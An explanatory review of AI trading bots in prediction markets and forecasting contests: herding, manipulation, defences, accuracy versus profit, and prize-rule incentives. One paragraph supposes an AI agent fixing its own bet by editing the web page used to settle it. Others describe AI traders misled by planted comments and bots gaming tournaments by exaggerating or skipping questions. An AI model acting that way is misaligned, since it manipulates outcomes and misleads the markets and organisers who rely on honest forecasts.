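Smart and colleagues found that small to moderate herding barely slowed the price's recovery. When the smaller traders copied the price completely, recovery was slower and the price swung back and forth. But their traders received a new signal about the election at every step, so even moderate herding could do more harm on a question with no news for weeks.

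AI traders would probably anchor on prices, because the language models that Tiwari and colleagues tested did so as forecasters. A market of such models would resemble the middle rows of the table more than the first. But the change in a model's stated probability when it sees a price doesn't show how much it would bet, and a bot that forms its estimate before looking at the price might not herd at all.

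### Planted information

Spreading false information costs less than buying contracts to move a price, and it can be profitable. Someone who buys 100 Yes contracts at 50 cents each, publishes a false report that raises the price to 70 cents, and sells at that price makes $20. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that comments on a market's page might move its price in the same way, but they did not test this.

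AI traders may be especially easy to manipulate, since many of them search the same web pages with similar models. In the asset markets that Ross and colleagues simulated, the AI traders all made the same mistake after reading the same misleading comments. A manipulator can move every bot built on a model by fooling that model, whereas some of the people who hear a false rumour usually know better.

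### Fixing the result

A market with more money in it is harder to distort but gives people more reason to change the outcome. With *b* = 100, someone who can guarantee an event priced at 5 cents can earn at most 100 × ln(20), or about $300, from the market maker. With *b* = 10,000, the limit is about $30,000. The expected loss from pushing a price from 50 to 70 cents rises by the same factor, from $8.72 to $872.

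The risk of manipulation is greatest when one person can easily change the result. Fixing most football matches takes several players or a referee, but a speaker can single-handedly decide a bet on whether they will say a particular word. An AI agent that can trade and act online might also be able to decide its own bet, for example by editing the public web page used to settle it.

Football has the most developed methods for detecting manipulation. The data company Sportradar, whose system compares odds during a match with a model's forecasts, flagged 721 suspicious football matches in 2024. *Integrity at Stake* (Winkelmann, Vienken and colleagues, 2026) examines the money bet as well as the odds, using a large European bookmaker's record of bets placed during 1,097 matches in Serie B, Italy's second division, from 2018 to 2021. The league had match-fixing scandals in earlier years.

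Their model predicts how much money customers will bet on each team in each minute. It accounts for the team's popularity and chance of winning, the score, red cards, the minute, and how active betting has been so far. They flagged any minute in which the model put the chance of a stake that large below 1 in 500. This produced 195 flags in 174 matches. The average flagged stake was 19 times the average for all minutes.

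The flagged bets did not appear to come from people who knew the result. The backed team won in only 17% of the flagged cases. It scored within three minutes of the bet 2.6% of the time, compared with 3.1% across all minutes. Betting the same amount each time would have lost 40%, far more than the bookmaker's average margin of 8.7%. In the first half of one match, four minutes stood out for heavy betting on Brescia to win, but the match ended in a draw.

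No fixes have been confirmed among these matches, so Winkelmann and colleagues could not measure how many fixes the method would catch. Even with a perfect model, a one-in-500 threshold would flag about 400 of the roughly 200,000 minutes by chance. If 1% of the matches had been fixed and the method had caught them all, only about 6% of the flagged matches would have been fixed. The method also examines each minute separately, so someone who spread a large bet over half an hour might go undetected.

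An exchange could monitor AI traders in the same way, by predicting normal trading from the news and the time left and looking for large deviations from that prediction. This would be harder with bots, because fifty of them reacting to the same headline can look like a coordinated attack, but logs of what each bot read before it traded would help tell the two apart. An exchange could also run its own test attacks and count how many the monitor catches and how many legitimate trades it flags.

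### Defences and their costs

Raising *b* makes price manipulation more expensive. At a *b* of 1,000, a manipulator who pushes the price from 50 to 70 cents can expect to lose $87, but the operator could lose up to $693 on a yes-or-no market, compared with $69 at a *b* of 100. The same increase in *b* also raises the potential profit from fixing the result tenfold. A larger market is therefore a good defence for questions about the weather, which traders can't control, but a poor one for questions about what a single official will announce.

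Averaging a price over time can limit the effect of brief manipulation. The October 2004 attack lasted three minutes, so even a 44-point drop throughout would have moved a one-hour average by only about 2 points. But the average also reflects real news slowly. Half an hour after a justified jump from 50% to 70%, it would still show 60%. A one-hour average would not have reduced the distortions on Manifold, which lasted for weeks.

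Position limits prevent a single rich trader from dominating a market. PredictIt, an American political exchange, limited each trader to $3,500 per market as of 2025, while some newer platforms allow positions in the millions. Position limits also stop a well-informed trader from correcting a large error, and a determined manipulator can recruit friends or open several accounts to get around them. Tournaments have a similar problem when one developer enters many bots.

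Choo and colleagues suggest regulating who may trade and telling the people who use the price about the rules, which could reduce both manipulation and unfounded suspicion. Insurance law offers a precedent for preventing outcome manipulation, since it generally doesn't let people insure the life of a stranger whose death would only benefit them. An exchange could similarly bar anyone who can influence an event from betting on it, but it would lose some of its best-informed traders and would have to find out who controls each AI agent.

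Operators of AI traders can reduce herding by having each bot record its own probability before it sees the price. This makes the bot's forecast somewhat less accurate, but the operator can combine it with the price afterwards, and has reason to check the market for manipulation if the two differ widely.

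## Why accuracy and profit are different measures

An operator who has every bot record a probability before it trades can measure each bot by its forecast score and its account balance. The score determines the balance exactly under one set of conditions, but not under ordinary trading conditions, where an accurate forecaster can earn less than an inaccurate one.

### When the balance is a score

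Suppose a Yes contract costs *P*, there is no margin or fee, and a bettor who believes the probability is *q*, which is above *P*, makes the full Kelly stake of (*q* − *P*)/(1 − *P*) of their wealth. This stake multiplies the bettor's wealth by *q*/*P* if the event happens and by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *P*) if it doesn't. In both cases the multiplier is the probability the bettor gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability the price gave it. The logarithm of the multiplier is therefore the bettor's logarithmic score minus the price's. Averaging over the true probabilities gives an identity that Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, use as the starting point for a test of AI bettors:

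expected log growth per bet = D(truth‖price) − D(truth‖belief).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(truth‖price) is how much worse the price scores, on average, than someone who knew the true probability. D(truth‖belief) is the same shortfall for the bettor. The bettor's wealth grows in the long run only if D(truth‖belief) is smaller than D(truth‖price).

A bettor can be on the right side of a price and still fail this condition. Suppose the true chance is 55%, the price is 50 cents, and the bettor believes 65%. The price's shortfall is 0.005 and the bettor's is 0.021, so log growth is −0.016 per bet. The bettor was right that Yes was underpriced, but staked 30% of their wealth on each bet, when someone who knew the true chance would have staked 10%. If 55 of 100 such bets win, $100 shrinks to about $20. The bettor would break even with a belief just under 60%.

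### Margin, stakes, timing and skipped bets

The bookmaker's margin can use up most of a real advantage. At decimal odds of 1.90 on each side, the margin is 5.3%, and a bettor who correctly believes one side has a 55% chance of winning should stake only 5% of their wealth. Expected growth per bet falls from 0.0050 without the margin to 0.0011 with it. The table shows what $100 becomes after 100 bets, 55 of which win.

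| Bettor | Fair odds of 2.00 | Odds of 1.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Believes 55%, full Kelly stake | $165 | $112 |
| Believes 65%, full Kelly stake | $20 | $13 |
| Believes 65%, a quarter of the Kelly stake | $160 | $111 |

The last two rows use the same forecast. Cutting the stake to a quarter nearly eliminates the cost of the bettor's overconfidence, because it is equivalent to moving the belief most of the way back to the price.

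If the bettor instead puts $1 on every bet, the forecast affects profit only by determining which side the bettor takes. At a price of 50 cents and a true chance of 55%, a bettor who forecasts 80% buys Yes and makes an average of 10 cents. A bettor who forecasts 49% is much closer to the truth but buys No and loses an average of 10 cents.

A trader's profit depends partly on timing, because the price of a contract changes over time. If a contract pays $1, a trader who buys at 50 cents and wins 55% of the time earns an average of 10% on the money staked, while a trader who waits until the price is 85 cents and wins 80% of the time loses an average of 6%.

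A bettor can skip questions, while a forecaster in a benchmark usually has to answer them all. Suppose all the market prices are near 50% and the betting odds are 1.90. A model is right on ten questions where the price is 10 points too low, and is 10 points too high on 90 others where the price is right. Its Brier score is worse than the market's. If it could recognise the ten questions and bet $1 on each, it would earn about $1.40 on average. If it bet $1 on every question, it would also lose about $4.50 on the other 90. Bettors who look for their largest disagreements with the market will find many of their own mistakes among them.

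### Traders who win more often and earn less

Traders who pick the winning side more often can still earn less. According to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, Joshua Della Vedova studied 222 million Polymarket trades for a 2026 paper and found that retail traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and earned $133 million.

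He split each trader's results into direction (whether the trader chose the winning side) and execution (whether the price was good). Among human traders, the two shared less than 1% of their variance. On average, bots took positions more than eight days before the contract settled, and casual traders about three days before. Quantpedia attributes roughly 70% of the bots' advantage to earlier entry and the rest to better order placement, such as posting offers instead of accepting them.

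Akey, Grégoire and colleagues also found in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* that successful Polymarket traders post offers while unsuccessful ones accept them. This fits the difference between makers' and takers' returns on Kalshi. In their data, 1% of the profitable users took 76.5% of the profits.

Della Vedova's result is weaker evidence against the value of forecasting than it appears. The share of winning trades does not measure the accuracy of a probability, because anyone can win more often by buying contracts at 85 cents. No group of traders won more often than the prices they paid implied. Some of what he counts as execution may also be forecasting, since a trader who buys at 50 cents a week before the price reaches 85 may have predicted the news that raised it.

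*Prediction Versus Execution* (LeCompte, 2026) classifies an account as a bot if it makes more than 50 trades a day or more than 1,000 in total. People who trade often can meet that definition, and accounts that lose their money early are less likely to reach 1,000 trades. Some of the bots' profit may therefore reflect which accounts survived.

Della Vedova repeated the analysis on 14.1 million stock option contracts. Direction and execution were again nearly separate skills, but this time the more accurate traders also earned more. Option traders choose a strike price and an expiry date as well as a direction, which gives an accurate forecaster more ways to profit.

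### A simulated season of football betting

Grady and colleagues tested whether AI agents could turn data into profitable bets. Each agent worked through the 2023–24 English Premier League season one matchday at a time, with a starting bankroll scaled to £100,000. It had match results going back to 1993, player statistics, past odds and a computer for building models. It could bet on a win for either side, a draw, or more or fewer than 2.5 total goals, at closing odds with a margin of about 5.3%. It had to place at least one bet per matchday, which could be as small as a penny. Its instructions were to maximize the bankroll's long-run growth.

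Five models each played the season five times. The last column shows how much worse the agent's logarithmic score was than the market's on the bets it placed.

| Model | Average return | Worst run | Best run | Gap to the market's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | −32.9% | +34.1% | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | −44.7% | +21.5% | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −100% | −14.3% | 0.054 |
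| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | −100% | +33.7% | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −100% | −77.7% | 0.080 |

Only three of the 25 runs made money, and six lost the whole bankroll. Accuracy and profit mostly agreed here, because the models that fell furthest behind the market's forecasts also lost the most, but stakes still made a large difference. GPT-5.4 placed 115 bets on average. By the growth identity, a full Kelly bettor who was 0.016 behind the price on each of 115 successive bets would have lost about 84% of the bankroll even at fair odds. GPT-5.4 lost 7.9%, partly because in one run it concluded that it couldn't beat the market and switched to penny bets.

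In seven of the 25 runs, the agent wrote Kelly code that it did not use when betting. Kimi K2.5, for example, wrote a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount and never used it. That run ended after an accidental bet of about £114,000, or 98% of the agent's remaining money, on Burnley against Luton.

The forecasts also had avoidable errors. Luton had not played in the top division since 1992, so the league data contained none of their matches. One GLM-5 agent noticed this and stopped betting on Luton's games, but kept betting on the two other promoted teams, which also had little recent data. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent misjudged the chances of draws or outsiders.

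Better methods were available. Grady and colleagues asked people who had worked at betting funds to write a 52-point checklist of good practice. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 26.5%. When the agent could read the checklist, its score rose to 55.0% and its average loss over three runs fell to 0.7%. A person with two years' experience with football models, who was given a week, made 5.1% on 39 bets. That person's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money over those bets, so the profit is weak evidence of skill.

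All the runs used the same 380 matches, so 25 runs provide much less evidence than 25 seasons would. The models' training data also extended past the end of the season. One GPT-5.4 agent wrote that it remembered Manchester City's 3–0 win at Burnley, but still followed its statistical model. Leaks of this kind would have raised returns, so they can't explain the losses. A more serious limitation is that the closing odds may reflect the announced line-ups, which the agents did not have before they bet.

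### Real money on Kalshi and Polymarket

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models trade with $10,000 each on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026, and all six lost money. The models could search the web, keep notes and make a decision every 15 to 45 minutes in a fixed list of markets. No model could put more than 15% of its account into one market.

| Model | Return on Kalshi | Share of settled positions that won | Return on Polymarket |
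|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 30.9% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 51.9% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 48.0% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 41.0% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 28.8% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0% |

On Kalshi, five of the models finished in the order of their win rates. The exception, GLM-4.7, had the smallest loss despite winning less than a third of its settled positions. It sold most positions before they settled, and its largest win at settlement was only $18.24.

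On Polymarket, where the models traded from 9 February and chose their own markets, Grok 4.1 Fast had the best return without making any trades. The Grok 4.20 test version won 71.4% of its settled positions but had a return of -1.9%, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and lost almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the choice of markets or better prices may explain why losses were smaller on Polymarket. But a model that trades little can't lose much, and the test lasted only a month.

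A leaderboard's end date can also change the result. On 6 February, the Grok 4.20 test version was up 15.5% on Kalshi. Five days later it lost 9% in a single session because several related positions settled against it at once.

The Kalshi test is weak evidence of general forecasting ability, because 71% to 97% of settled positions, depending on the model, were on the weather. Zhang and colleagues measured win rates but did not compare the models' stated probabilities with the prices, so a loss could have come from bad forecasts, the gap between bid and ask prices, or selling early. They also gave four newer models three days of simulated trading, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.0% on Polymarket and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.1%. Three days is too short to compare the models, and simulated orders were always filled, while real ones often were not.

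### One dollar on every market

The benchmark Prophet Arena separates the forecast from the trading decision. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models the same news summaries and market prices for 1,367 Kalshi events that settled before 11 October 2025. Each model stated a probability for every market in an event. A fixed rule then put $1 on whichever side had the higher expected return according to that probability. The average return is the amount returned per dollar bet, so 1 means breaking even.

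| Forecaster | Brier score | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.943 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.899 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.805 |

GPT-5 was slightly more accurate than the price and still lost 5.7 cents per dollar. Claude Sonnet 4 was less accurate than the price but lost less than the rule did with the price as its forecast. Both comparisons with the price are within the margin of error. The 95% interval for GPT-5's own return per dollar is about 0.90 to 0.985, so its loss is unlikely to be luck.

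The betting rule makes the return a poor measure of accuracy. It stakes the same amount on every market, however little the model disagrees with the price, so a model that gives 11% to a contract priced at 10 cents spends as much as one that gives it 40%. A dollar buys ten contracts at 10 cents but only about one at 90 cents, so cheap contracts have a large influence on the average return, and the favourite-longshot bias makes those contracts poor value.

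The models had also seen the market price before answering, which probably helped bring their Brier scores close to the market's. Several models were more accurate than the price long before an event settled, but the price became more accurate in the final hours. Yang and colleagues therefore left out forecasts made in the last three hours. A trader using these models would have reason to bet early, when the models did best against the price.

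### The same forecasts under five trading rules

*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the forecasts fixed and changed only the trading rule. It replayed saved prices and probabilities from Raven-Agent, a trading agent on Polymarket, under five rules. The agent's filter rejected trades when its data were old, its confidence was low, the market was too thin, or the agent already had too much money on the same event.

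| Trading rule | Trades | Return on money staked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast above the price | 58 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| Same trades, staked in proportion to the gap between forecast and price | 58 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 when the gap exceeds 5 points | 48 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| $10 on trades that pass the agent's filter | 42 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
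| A quarter of the Kelly stake on trades that pass the filter | 42 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

Returns therefore differed by more than 70 percentage points with no change in the forecasts. The forecasts' Brier score on the settled trades was 0.329, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Someone who saw only the last row would wrongly conclude that the agent was good at forecasting.

Staking in proportion to the gap did badly because the largest gaps were often the agent's largest mistakes. Kelly stakes also rise with the gap, but for the same gap they are larger on more expensive contracts. With a gap of 10 points, the full Kelly stake is 12.5% of the bankroll on a 20-cent contract and 50% on an 80-cent one. This and the 16 trades that the filter removed may explain part of the difference between the second and last rows.

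The evidence for the profitable rule is weak. Wang and colleagues tested it on 42 trades made by their own system, some of which had not settled and were valued at the current price. They calculated their intervals as if the trades were independent, although several markets could depend on the same events. On a larger set of 132 filtered trades with equal stakes, the return was 5.9% and the interval included zero. The replay is stronger evidence that the choice of trading rule affects profit than that this particular rule is profitable.

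Wang and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which Jang, Kim and Zhang trained an agent to predict outcomes more accurately while keeping its trading rule fixed. The agent's accuracy improved but its returns got worse, and the most accurate version lost 14.8%.

### What a profit leaderboard can show

These tests used models from 2025 and early 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger ones since. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the football or real-money tests with the newer models, although Grady and colleagues plan a live version of theirs. Prophet Arena updates continuously, but the returns above stop in October 2025. In the summer 2026 Metaculus season, the best ten bots were statistically indistinguishable from professional forecasters, so the earlier losses are weak evidence about what current systems would earn.

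A sustained profit is good evidence that a trader bought contracts for less than they were worth, which is what an investor choosing a trading system wants to know. It doesn't show how the trader found them. One Kalshi system reportedly turned $35 into $2 million. A Kelly bettor who knew that every 50-cent contract had a 55% chance of paying out would need about 2,200 bets to do that. If the account is accurate, the system clearly has an advantage, but the advantage could be speed or income from posting offers, and neither would help someone who wants a probability for next year's election.

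A loss is even harder to interpret. An agent that loses 8% in the football test might have forecasts no better than the odds, or good forecasts that could not cover a 5.3% margin. On the bets the agents placed in that test, the market's probabilities were more accurate than theirs, so the first explanation holds for those bets. The scores don't show how the agents would have done on the matches they skipped.

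The organiser of a trading contest who wants to learn about forecasting should therefore collect a probability for every question, including those the bot does not trade on, and record the price at that moment. The organiser can then score the forecasts against the price and calculate what each bot would have earned under several fixed staking rules. A bot that does well under all of them probably has useful forecasts, while one that does well only under its own rule may rank highly because of how it traded. Without those records, a bot that never trades can come first simply because the others lost money.

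## How prizes and entry rules change what forecasters report

An organiser who collects a probability for every question can compare forecasters fairly only if they report the probabilities they believe. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting honestly, but most contests award prizes for finishing near the top. A forecaster can often raise the chance of finishing first by accepting a worse expected score.

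Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters, one question and one prize. The first believes an event has an 80% chance, and the second honestly reports 90%. If the first reports 80%, she wins only when the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 91%, she wins whenever it happens, which she thinks is 80% likely. Reporting 91% worsens her expected Brier score only from 0.160 to 0.172.

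### Picking against the crowd in sports pools

Entrants in a sports pool pay a fee and predict the winners of a set of games, and the best entry takes the pot. Suppose the pool covers one game, the favourite has a 70% chance, and everyone else has picked it. An entrant who also picks the favourite always ties with the others and gets an equal share of the pot. An entrant who picks the underdog has a 30% chance of taking the whole pot. The favourite is therefore the better pick with three entrants, when an equal share is a third of the pot, but the underdog is better with four, when an equal share is a quarter.

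*The Madness of Multiple Entries in March Madness* (2024) credits Clair and Letscher (2007) with showing that the best entry in a pool on the American college basketball tournament depends on the pool's size. It also depends on how many other entrants pick the same team. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* cites Metrick's 1996 finding that entrants in these pools pick the heaviest favourites too often. Suppose 1,000 people enter a pool and those who name the champion split the pot. If 400 people pick a team with a 25% chance of winning, each of their entries is worth 0.06% of the pot on average. If 50 people pick a team with a 15% chance, each of theirs is worth 0.3%, almost five times as much.

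The same reasoning has won a contest scored on probabilities. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, runs one each year on the basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

### Twenty entrants and one even-odds question

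Suppose 20 forecasters compete for one prize on a question whose true probability is 50%. Nineteen of them answer 41%, 42%, and so on up to 59%. If the last forecaster honestly answers 50%, she can't win, because the person at 59% beats her if the event happens and the person at 41% beats her if it doesn't. If she answers 60%, she wins half the time, and her expected Brier score worsens only from 0.25 to 0.26.

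The other forecasters can do the same, so answers move toward 0% and 100%. If all 20 end up choosing 0% or 100% at random, each has a 5% chance of the prize, the same as if everyone had answered 50%. But their expected Brier scores double from 0.25 to 0.5.

A simple average of exaggerated forecasts can be more accurate than a simple average of honest ones, according to a 2013 model that Witkowski and colleagues cite. Honest forecasters all include the public information they share, so the average gives it too much weight. Exaggeration counteracts this, much as extremising does. But an organiser can instead collect honest forecasts and choose how much to extremise them. Exaggeration also makes it harder to tell which forecasters are good.

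### Why the best forecaster may not win

The prize can go to someone other than the most accurate forecaster even if everyone is honest. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 yes-or-no questions. Each contestant's forecast was the true probability plus or minus a fixed error, with the sign chosen at random for each question. The errors ranged evenly from 0 percentage points for the best contestant to 30 for the worst. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate contestant never won.

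The best contestants gave nearly identical forecasts and so got nearly identical scores. Less accurate contestants did worse on average, but their scores varied more, and with so many of them a few got lucky. Suppose each of 100 questions has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster always scores 0.25, while a rival who answers 40% or 60% at random averages 0.26. Aldous puts the rival's chance of beating the perfect forecaster at around 15%. Against 20 such rivals, the perfect forecaster would come first about 5% of the time, no more often than if the winner were picked at random.

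The paradox depends on the best contestants being very close to the truth. When Aldous set the errors to range from 15 to 45 points, more accurate contestants were more likely to win, though the winner was still often not among the very best. He also assumed that contestants' errors were independent, and notes that people working from the same evidence tend to err in the same direction. Bots that run on the same few language models probably also err together, which leaves fewer chances for a lucky deviation. The superforecasters of the Good Judgment Project stayed accurate in the years after their selection, so their first results were not mostly luck.

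### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that if forecasts and outcomes fully determine a contest's winner, honest reporting cannot always be strictly the best strategy. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, so some false report must do as well as the honest one. They therefore designed a lottery, called ELF, to choose the winner.

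1. Give each forecaster a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score.
2. Start each of the *n* forecasters with a 1/*n* chance of the prize.
3. Add 1/*n* times the difference between the forecaster's score and the average score of the others.
4. Draw one winner using these chances.

The score differences cancel out, so the forecasters' chances of winning always add up to 100%. A forecaster can't influence the others' scores, so she can only raise her chance of winning by raising her own expected score, which is highest when she reports what she believes. In the example with forecasts of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of the prize if she reports her true belief of 80%, and 49.4% if she reports 95%.

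The drawback is that luck largely decides the prize. No forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, where *n* is the number of forecasters, which is 0.7% with the 274 bots in Metaculus' summer 2026 season. Witkowski and colleagues proved that with two forecasters and one question, under mild conditions, no other contest that rewards honest reporting is better at picking the more accurate forecaster.

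With many questions, the organiser can hold a separate lottery on each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. Forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe if they think the questions are unrelated. The most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows, but this can take a very large number. In Aldous's simulated tournament, a contestant with a typical error of 10 points outscored one with an error of 15 points 78% of the time over 100 questions. With a lottery on each question, the better contestant would win only about 55% of the time, and would need more than 4,000 questions to reach 78%. With 274 bots and 300 questions, the expected number of lottery wins is 1.09 for an average bot and 1.15 for a bot with a Brier score 0.05 better.

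Rafael Frongillo and colleagues later proved in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) that this method needs a number of questions roughly proportional to *n* × ln(*n*). If the organiser accepts nearly honest reports, standard algorithms from online learning, a branch of machine learning, need a number of questions that grows only with ln(*n*).

One algorithm of this kind makes each forecaster's chance of winning proportional to *e* raised to *η* times their total score, where the organiser chooses *η*. Suppose one bot's total Brier score over 300 questions is 15 points better than that of each of its 273 rivals, which are tied. With *η* = 0.5, the leader has an 87% chance of the prize, but a bot that has little chance of winning and believes an event is 70% likely does best to report about 75%. With *η* = 0.1, the same bot does best to report about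 71%, but the leader's chance falls to 1.6%.

### The prize formula Metaculus uses

Metaculus pays many entrants instead of one. It adds up each entrant's peer scores, squares the total, and splits the prize pool in proportion to the squares. Anyone with a negative total gets nothing. *Introducing Simpler Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example with $1,000 in prizes and 30 questions. A forecaster who averages +40 has a total of 1,200 and wins $762, while an equally good forecaster who joins halfway has a total of 600 and wins $190. A forecaster who averages +10 wins $48.

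Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that prizes proportional to total score would have given everyone a very small share, so Metaculus compared several steeper formulas on past tournaments. Under the exponential formula in the table, the prize grows as *e* raised to the average peer score times a constant.

| Formula | Best forecaster's share of the prizes | Top ten's share | Prize kept after joining halfway |
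|---|---|---|---|
| Previous formula | 41% | 61% | 39% |
| Square of total baseline score | 12% | 59% | 25% |
| Square of total peer score | 21% | 73% | 25% |
| Exponential of average peer score | 31% | 65% | 3% |

Squaring still gives bots some reason to exaggerate, because the average of a squared total rises with how much the total varies, but the effect is tiny for strong bots. Suppose a bot believes 70% and all the others say 60%. Its best report is about 70.2% if it expects a total of 5,000 from the other questions, and about 72% if it expects only 500. In spring 2026, the tenth-placed bot had a total of 3,750, so the main contenders for prizes had almost no reason to exaggerate. This supports Metaculus' description of the formula as "essentially proper" when a tournament has many independent questions.

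Weak bots have more reason to gamble than strong ones. A negative total loses no money, so a bot equally likely to finish at −1,000 or +1,000 expects four times the prize of one equally likely to finish at −500 or +500. But even a total of +1,000 would have won only about 3% of the spring winner's prize.

The formula can't remove the reward for rank. A company may care more about the publicity from first place than about a few thousand dollars, which gives it the same reason to exaggerate its forecasts as a single prize would. Some evidence suggests that successful bots do the opposite. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) reports that most winning bots cap their forecasts, which keeps them away from 0% and 100%. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that gambling on extreme forecasts is a poor strategy over hundreds of questions.

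### Entering several bots

Someone with several entries can spread them across different outcomes. If one bot answers 0% and another answers 100% on a single question, one of them is certain to get a perfect score. In the example with 100 even-odds questions, a bot that answers 40% or 60% at random beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. With ten such bots, at least one beats the perfect forecaster more than three-quarters of the time.

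Sports pools often let one person submit several entries. *The Madness of Multiple Entries in March Madness* cites a 2019 figure of 3.7 entries per person. *Entropy-Based Strategies for Multi-Bracket Pools* (2023) looks for how random a batch of entries should be to earn the most, both in these pools and in the pick six, a racetrack bet on the winners of six races.

Under Metaculus' formula, a user could gain by entering copies of a bot even if their forecasts were identical, because each copy would collect a prize. The limit of one prize-eligible bot per user is meant to prevent this. Metaculus' general rules also disqualify anyone who enters a contest more than once, including through extra accounts. Its *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* requires bot makers to let staff inspect their code.

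A limit per user leaves open whether two employees of one company may each enter a bot. The first tournament, in 2024, explicitly limited each team to one bot. In spring 2026, Preseen-Atlas finished second and Preseen-Chestnut fifth. Their names suggest a common owner, though perhaps only one was eligible for prizes. A developer may enter two bots to compare designs rather than to game the contest, but entering both still raises the chance that at least one places high.

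### Skipping questions

An entrant who chooses which questions to answer can look better than one who answers them all. If a contest ranks forecasters by average Brier score, someone who answers only questions with a 99% chance of Yes expects a score of about 0.01 without unusual skill. Peer scores remove this advantage because they compare forecasters with each other, and everyone does well on an easy question. Sylvain tested the formulas by adding five questions as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. A forecaster's total baseline score rose from 1,200 to 1,700, while the total peer score stayed at 600.

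Metaculus counts an unanswered question as zero and ranks bots by their total score, so a bot can't secure a high rank by stopping early while its average is high. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that futuresearch and winstonBot had averages high enough for the top five, but they finished 41st and 21st because they answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 questions. Metaculus squares the total to set prizes, so a bot that answers half as many questions as another, equally well, earns a quarter as much.

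When bots are scored relative to each other and a skipped question scores zero, a bot gains by skipping questions on which it expects to do worse than the others. The organiser then has fewer forecasts to combine, and the bot's total score partly measures how well it judges its own weaknesses. An organiser who needs every answer could score a missing forecast as if it were 50%, which would usually make skipping a mistake.

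Questions that stay open for months can reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Metaculus gives the example of whether a person will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve early only as Yes. If scoring stopped at resolution, a forecaster could gain by starting near 100% and lowering the forecast later. Metaculus therefore averages the score over the whole planned period, counting the days after an early resolution as zero. The bot tournaments avoid the problem by scoring only the forecast in place at one set time.

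### Copying visible forecasts

Copying the crowd can be a strong strategy. According to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark*, its community forecast would have finished second in the bot contest for the fourth quarter of 2024. Visible forecasts also help entrants compete for rank, because a leader can copy the runner-up's answers to keep its lead and a bot that is behind can avoid the leader's answers.

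In the first tournament, Metaculus hid the community forecast for the 24 hours each question was open and kept the bots' written explanations private until the question closed. It later opened questions at random times for only an hour or two, which left less time to look up other people's answers. In spring 2026 it also hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

These measures don't stop bots from copying other sites. The 2024 rules explicitly allowed bots to use public forecasts from other platforms, so a bot could submit the Polymarket price where a matching market existed. The benchmark ForecastBench even gives entrants the market price, as *The Copier Line* describes. Hiding the community forecast is therefore most effective against copying on questions that no market covers.

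Other contests score everyone's forecasts as of a fixed date. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* based its $10,000 in prizes on a snapshot of all forecasts on 17 January and ignored later updates. This treats early and late entrants equally, but it rewards waiting until the last minute to copy other forecasts if they are visible beforehand.

If entrants don't trust the organiser to keep forecasts secret, they can use a cryptographic commitment. Each entrant combines the forecast with a long random number, runs the result through a hash function, and publishes the output before the deadline. Nobody can work out the forecast from the output. Once the question closes, the entrant publishes the forecast and the random number, and anyone can check that they produce the same output. The organiser has to require entrants to reveal their forecasts before the outcome is known,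 or give the worst possible score to those who don't. Otherwise entrants could reveal only the forecasts that turned out well.

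## Scoring forecasters against the market price

An organiser who can't stop entrants from copying a market price can still measure what they add to it by scoring the price as if it were another entrant. Sports bettors judge their own bets in a similar way.

### Closing line value

The closing line is the last price before an event starts. *Closing Line Value (CLV) demystified by expert Joseph Buchdahl* traces the term to American point-spread betting, but bettors now use it for any kind of odds. Closing line value is how much better a bettor's price was than the closing line. Suppose someone bets on a team at odds of 2.10 and the market closes at 1.90 on each side. Removing the bookmaker's margin turns 1.90 into 2.00, so the closing line value is 2.10/2.00 − 1, or 5%. If 2.00 is the right price, the team wins half the time and a $100 bet at 2.10 returns $105 on average.

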